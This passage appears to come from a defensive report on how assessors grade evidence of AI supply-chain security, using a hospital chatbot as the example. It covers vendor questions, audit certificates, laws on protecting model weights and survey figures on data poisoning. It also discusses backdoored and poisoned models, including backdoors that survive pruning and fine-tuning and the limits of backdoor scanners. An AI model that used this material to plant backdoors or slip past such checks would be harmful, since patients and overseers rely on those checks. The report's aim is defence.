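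The guide describes ten kinds of risk and gives a key question for each. The March edition tells buyers to use these questions when they deal with vendors. Nearly all the questions begin with "how", and a vendor can answer any of them confidently without providing evidence. The table lists five questions that concern tampering, each with an answer that an assessor should not accept and the evidence to ask for instead.

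| The agencies' question, in short | An answer that is only a statement | Stronger evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| How do you know that nobody has tampered with your training data? | "We use trusted sources" | The source log, the hashes and a list of failed checks; results of a trial in which staff planted false records and counted how many the screening caught |
| How do you verify that a saved model is sound? | "We scan every model" | A signature over the whole model folder that the buyer can verify |
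| How do you know that nobody has maliciously modified the model? | "Only authorised staff have access" | A register of every release, with its hash and approver; backdoor tests with their detection and false-alarm rates |
| How do you keep associated software from adding weaknesses? | "We keep everything up to date" | A bill of materials with exact versions; records of what the supplier did when attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 |
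| How do you avoid risk from a third party's poor security? | "Our suppliers are certified" | Contracts that give the supplier a right to audit, and the reports from audits it has carried out |

Asking a supplier about a real event, as in the LiteLLM question, can get past prepared answers. A supplier can write a good policy in an afternoon, but it cannot easily invent consistent emails, tickets and installation records from a particular day in March. The answer also shows how quickly the supplier knew whether it used the affected package.

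None of the ten questions covers the system prompt, so the hospital should add one that does. It could ask any supplier that runs one of its chatbots to show the last five changes to the prompt, with the author, approver and test results for each.

The March edition also made the advice on contracts more specific. The October edition told organisations to include security requirements, and the March edition gives examples, such as a right to audit the supplier, limits on using the customer's data for training, requirements to keep the service running, and a written division of responsibilities. It also tells organisations to make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The right to audit is the most valuable of these to an assessor, because it obliges the supplier to provide records that the assessor could otherwise only request. Large providers will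 often refuse this right to a single hospital, which may have to rely on an independent auditor's report instead.

The Australian Signals Directorate points out that comparing a model's live results with a standard dataset is useless if someone has altered that dataset too. An assessor should therefore check the hash of the hospital's monitoring set before reading the scores.

The revised guide is also more cautious about security tools. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that scanners had proved effective against some kinds of malware hidden in model weights. In the March edition, the directorate removed that sentence and advised users to judge a tool's reputation and effectiveness before relying on it. Results for backdoor scanners support this advice, since outside tests of Microsoft's scanner were less favourable than Microsoft's own.

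The guide is less cautious about repairing models, saying that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning and disrupt hidden malware. That may be true of malware, which works only if its bytes are unchanged. But backdoors have survived both pruning and further training in several experiments, so fine-tuning should not count as evidence that a model is clean.

Nobody certifies that an organisation has followed this guidance, and the agencies let each organisation decide which measures to adopt. A supplier's claim to follow it counts as a statement, the weakest evidence on the scale, until the supplier provides something the assessor can check.

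### Certificates and audit reports

Many suppliers will answer a list of questions by sending a certificate, whose value depends on what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and assignment of responsibilities. An independent body issues the certificate after auditing the organisation's documents and the records showing that staff follow them. The certificate covers the management system and not any particular model, so a certified company could still ship a model with a backdoor.

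A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's findings on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures. As evidence, a Type 1 report is little better than a policy, while a Type 2 report is a set of operating records that an independent auditor has sampled. The supplier pays for the work and chooses which of its systems the report covers. An assessor should check that these include the systems that store model files and prompts, because a report that covers only the company's billing platform would still be called a SOC 2 report.

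Other documents set requirements but don't include an audit. NIST has been developing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, along with overlays, which adapt its detailed catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. ETSI, a European standards body, has written baseline security requirements for AI in EN 304 223. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, has been developing a verification standard for AI applications, which lists requirements that testers can check. These documents are closer to the technical measures in the hospital's system than ISO/IEC 42001 is. But a supplier that cites one of them shows only what it was aiming at, so the assessor still has to find out who checked the result and how.

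| Document | Main subject | Who normally checks | Evidence it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | Policies, with some operating records |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Design of controls on one date | Accounting firm | Policies that an outsider has reviewed |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Operation of controls over a period | Accounting firm | Operating records that an outsider has sampled |
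| NIST's profile and overlays | Security outcomes and controls for AI | The organisation itself, or an assessor it hires | A statement, unless an assessor reports on it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security of AI systems | The organisation itself, or an assessor it hires | A statement, unless an assessor reports on it |
| OWASP's AI verification standard | Technical requirements for AI applications | The organisation's own testers or hired ones | Test results, if the supplier shares them |

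ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, reports in *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* that 26% of surveyed organisations follow no AI governance framework. The EU AI Act was the most common reference point, at 45%, followed by NIST at 26%. Because the Act is a law rather than a checklist of controls, an organisation that names it may still have no detailed security requirements to show an assessor.

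### Legal duties to protect model weights

The laws that deal most directly with model security apply to developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It also makes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, reportable if it results in death or injury.

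This law is one of the few that mention changing weights as well as stealing them. The document it makes public is a framework, which counts as a written policy on the evidence scale. Readers learn from it what the developer intends to do, though a developer that breaks a published promise risks a penalty. The incident rule covers only the most serious outcomes. If someone altered a model's weights and the developer noticed before anyone came to harm, that part of the rule's definition of an incident would not apply.

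The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and its security section deals mainly with unauthorised access and theft. Measures that protect the model's weights from theft also make them harder to alter, but they don't protect a customer who downloads an altered copy from somewhere else.

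The hospital would probably gain little from either law. Both impose these duties only on models trained with very large amounts of computing, and a model with 8 billion weights normally falls well below the thresholds. California's wording about modification also concerns unreleased weights, and the hospital's base model is public. The hospital relies on the provider's signature and its own checks for protection. The accuracy and security rules in Article 15 of the AI Act could apply to the chatbot itself, if it counts as high-risk.

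### Surveys of how often data poisoning happens

An assessor deciding how much evidence to demand will want to know how common tampering attacks are. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) found that 26% of organisations had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous year. That would make it more common than social engineering (21%) or ransomware (19%).

IO, which sells a platform that helps organisations comply with security standards, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to question 3,001 security managers for its report (IO, 2025). Censuswide surveyed 2,000 managers in the UK and 1,001 in the US between 23 July and 7 August 2025. It asked them which types of security incident their business had experienced in the previous 12 months, and data poisoning was one of the answers.

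The sample is large enough that, if it were random, the margin of error on the 26% figure would be about 1.6 percentage points. But it is unclear what respondents meant by their answers. IO's press release describes poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains an AI system, but the question printed in the report includes no definition. Some respondents may have counted any case of bad data in an AI tool, or an attempt that failed. If one in four did so, the survey would have produced nearly the same result even if no organisation had been poisoned.

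A reported rate of a quarter also seems too high given how difficult poisoning is to detect. An organisation can report an incident only if it has suffered one and recognised it. Most organisations that use AI rent a finished model and never see its training data. Those that train models would have to catch planted text that often passes filters, benchmarks and human review.

Other answers in the same survey raise doubts about its reliability. According to Muncaster, 71% of respondents said that their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or for breaking data protection rules, and 30% reported fines of more than £250,000. That 71% is about 2,100 respondents, but the UK's data protection regulator announces a few dozen fines a year at most, so many people must have misunderstood the question or answered it carelessly. The press release also reports that the share of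 organisations using AI, machine learning or blockchain for security rose from 27% to 79% in a year. A jump that large suggests that the questions or the respondents had changed. The 2024 survey had only 1,020 respondents in these two countries.

The figure may nevertheless have reached official guidance. In October 2025, a month after IO's announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that 2025 research had found that around 25% of organisations were victims of data poisoning. The directorate did not name the research, but IO's press release, headlined "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning", is a likely source. The March 2026 edition of the guidance replaced "around 25%" with "several organisations".

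That change may not be a retraction, since the same revision replaced two other survey percentages, on data leaks and on breaches of AI systems, with similarly vague words, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists none of these changes in its summary of significant changes. But anyone who still quotes the 25% figure as the agencies' view is quoting a version they have replaced.

A survey by the research company Gartner (2025) asked about a different attack, made through an AI application's prompt. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, 32% said that their organisation had experienced one in the previous 12 months. This figure is easier to believe, because anyone can type a malicious request into a public chatbot and staff can see it in the logs. However, it includes attacks that failed, and the hospital would probably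 experience one within a day of launching its chatbot.

Gartner's survey found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, while IO's found that 20% had experienced a deepfake or cloning incident. The surveys used different samples and wording, and the threefold gap shows how much such choices can matter. Respondents may also not know whether they were attacked. According to the title of ISACA's article, a third of European organisations could not tell whether an AI-powered attack had hit them.

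The surveys are therefore good evidence that security managers worry about these attacks, but not of how often the attacks succeed. The hospital should base its precautions on how much an attack would harm its patients and how easily someone could carry it out. Both are much easier to estimate than the share of organisations that have suffered an attack.

### Whether a good assessment predicts resistance

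Comparing reported incidents could give the wrong answer about whether organisations that do well in assessments are harder to attack, because organisations with better monitoring detect more of the tampering. Suppose intruders make ten changes at each of two hospitals, and one hospital detects eight while the other detects two. In a survey, the hospital with better monitoring would appear to have had four times as many incidents.

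A fairer study would have the same testers attack certified and uncertified organisations of similar size, without knowing which was which, and count the changes they made. It would also record the kind of evidence each organisation had produced beforehand. If operating records predicted the results better than policies did, assessors would have data to support preferring operating records. At present, the evidence scale's ranking is based mostly on reasoning about how each kind of evidence can fail.

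Individual cases offer some support for testing security measures by trying to defeat them. Hugging Face's scans missed altered chat templates and Eurostar's server accepted edited conversations, and both flaws came to light only through deliberate attempts by outsiders.

These cases also make ordinary assessment look less effective than it is. Researchers publish when an attack works, but people rarely write about an audit that led a company to fix a vulnerability before anyone exploited it. A certificate may help by making an organisation keep logs and install updates, even if it doesn't show whether a system has backdoors. IO recommends ISO/IEC 42001 for similar reasons, though it also sells help with obtaining the certificate.

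### Grading the hospital's evidence

Suppose an insurer sends an assessor to the hospital. It has taken most of the measures in the earlier sections but has not yet hired anyone to attack its system. Its chatbot runs on two rented servers that support attestation, and the provider of its base model did not sign the files. The assessor lists each claim separately and grades the best evidence for it.

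| Claim | Best evidence | Grade | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 records have not changed since approval | The external auditor's copy of the signed root, which the assessor recomputes | Checkable proof | Nothing needed for this claim |
| Fine-tuning used those records | The training program's log of its hash check | Operating record | Repeating the training and comparing the results, if it is repeatable |
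| The records contain no planted errors | Notes from pharmacists who read 5,200 of them | Operating record | A trial with known errors to measure how many the pharmacists catch |
| The base model is the one the provider released | A hash that the hospital recorded after downloading | Checkable proof, but only from the download onwards | A signature, or a hash that the provider publishes elsewhere |
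| The base model has no backdoor | A scan that found nothing | Test, limited to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect | Scans of other kinds; tests of topics as well as phrases |
| The provider's pretraining data was clean | A sentence in the provider's documentation | Supplier's statement | A base model whose provider publishes its training data |
| The servers started with approved software | Signed attestation reports | Checkable proof | Restarting more often, so that the reports are recent |
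| Outsiders cannot reach the management network | An email from the cloud company | Supplier's statement | A test from one of the hospital's own servers |
| Only approved system prompts go live | The release log, with two names for each version | Operating record | A trial in which one person tries to release a prompt alone |
| Staff would notice an altered dose | A year of monitoring results | Operating record | A drill with an altered leaflet on a copy of the system |

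Averaging these grades would mislead the insurer because the result would look respectable. Three claims have checkable proof, but someone who reached the management network could bypass most of the other protections, and the only evidence that outsiders cannot reach it is an email. The assessor should report each claim separately and say which weakly graded claim could cause the most damage if it were false.

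The hospital can also use that comparison to decide where to spend its money. More evidence about the 20,000 records would add almost nothing, because the hash tree already shows whether they have changed. With the cloud company's permission, a tester could spend a day trying to reach the management network. If the company refuses, the hospital can ask for the relevant part of the company's SOC 2 Type 2 report, which would raise the grade of the evidence from a statement to an operating record.

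The hospital would probably learn more from the drill with an altered leaflet than from any other item in the table. A staff member changes a maximum dose from 8 tablets to 18 on a separate copy of the chatbot that no patient sees, without telling the people who watch the alarms. The assessor then measures how long they take to notice, and checks whether they find the right leaflet and can list the test conversations that used it. The drill tests the hashes, the nightly questions, the logs and the recovery plan together.

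The provider's statement about its pretraining data is weak evidence, and the hospital cannot strengthen it, but the assessor can record what depends on it. Signatures and attestation cannot reveal a backdoor that came from that data, so the hospital's remaining protection would be its own tests and a rule that the software takes doses from approved leaflets rather than from the model's memory.

Each grade applies only to the version that the assessor examined, so it needs a date and a hash of that version. An insurer that receives last year's table can compare the hashes with the current ones and ask for new evidence only where they differ.
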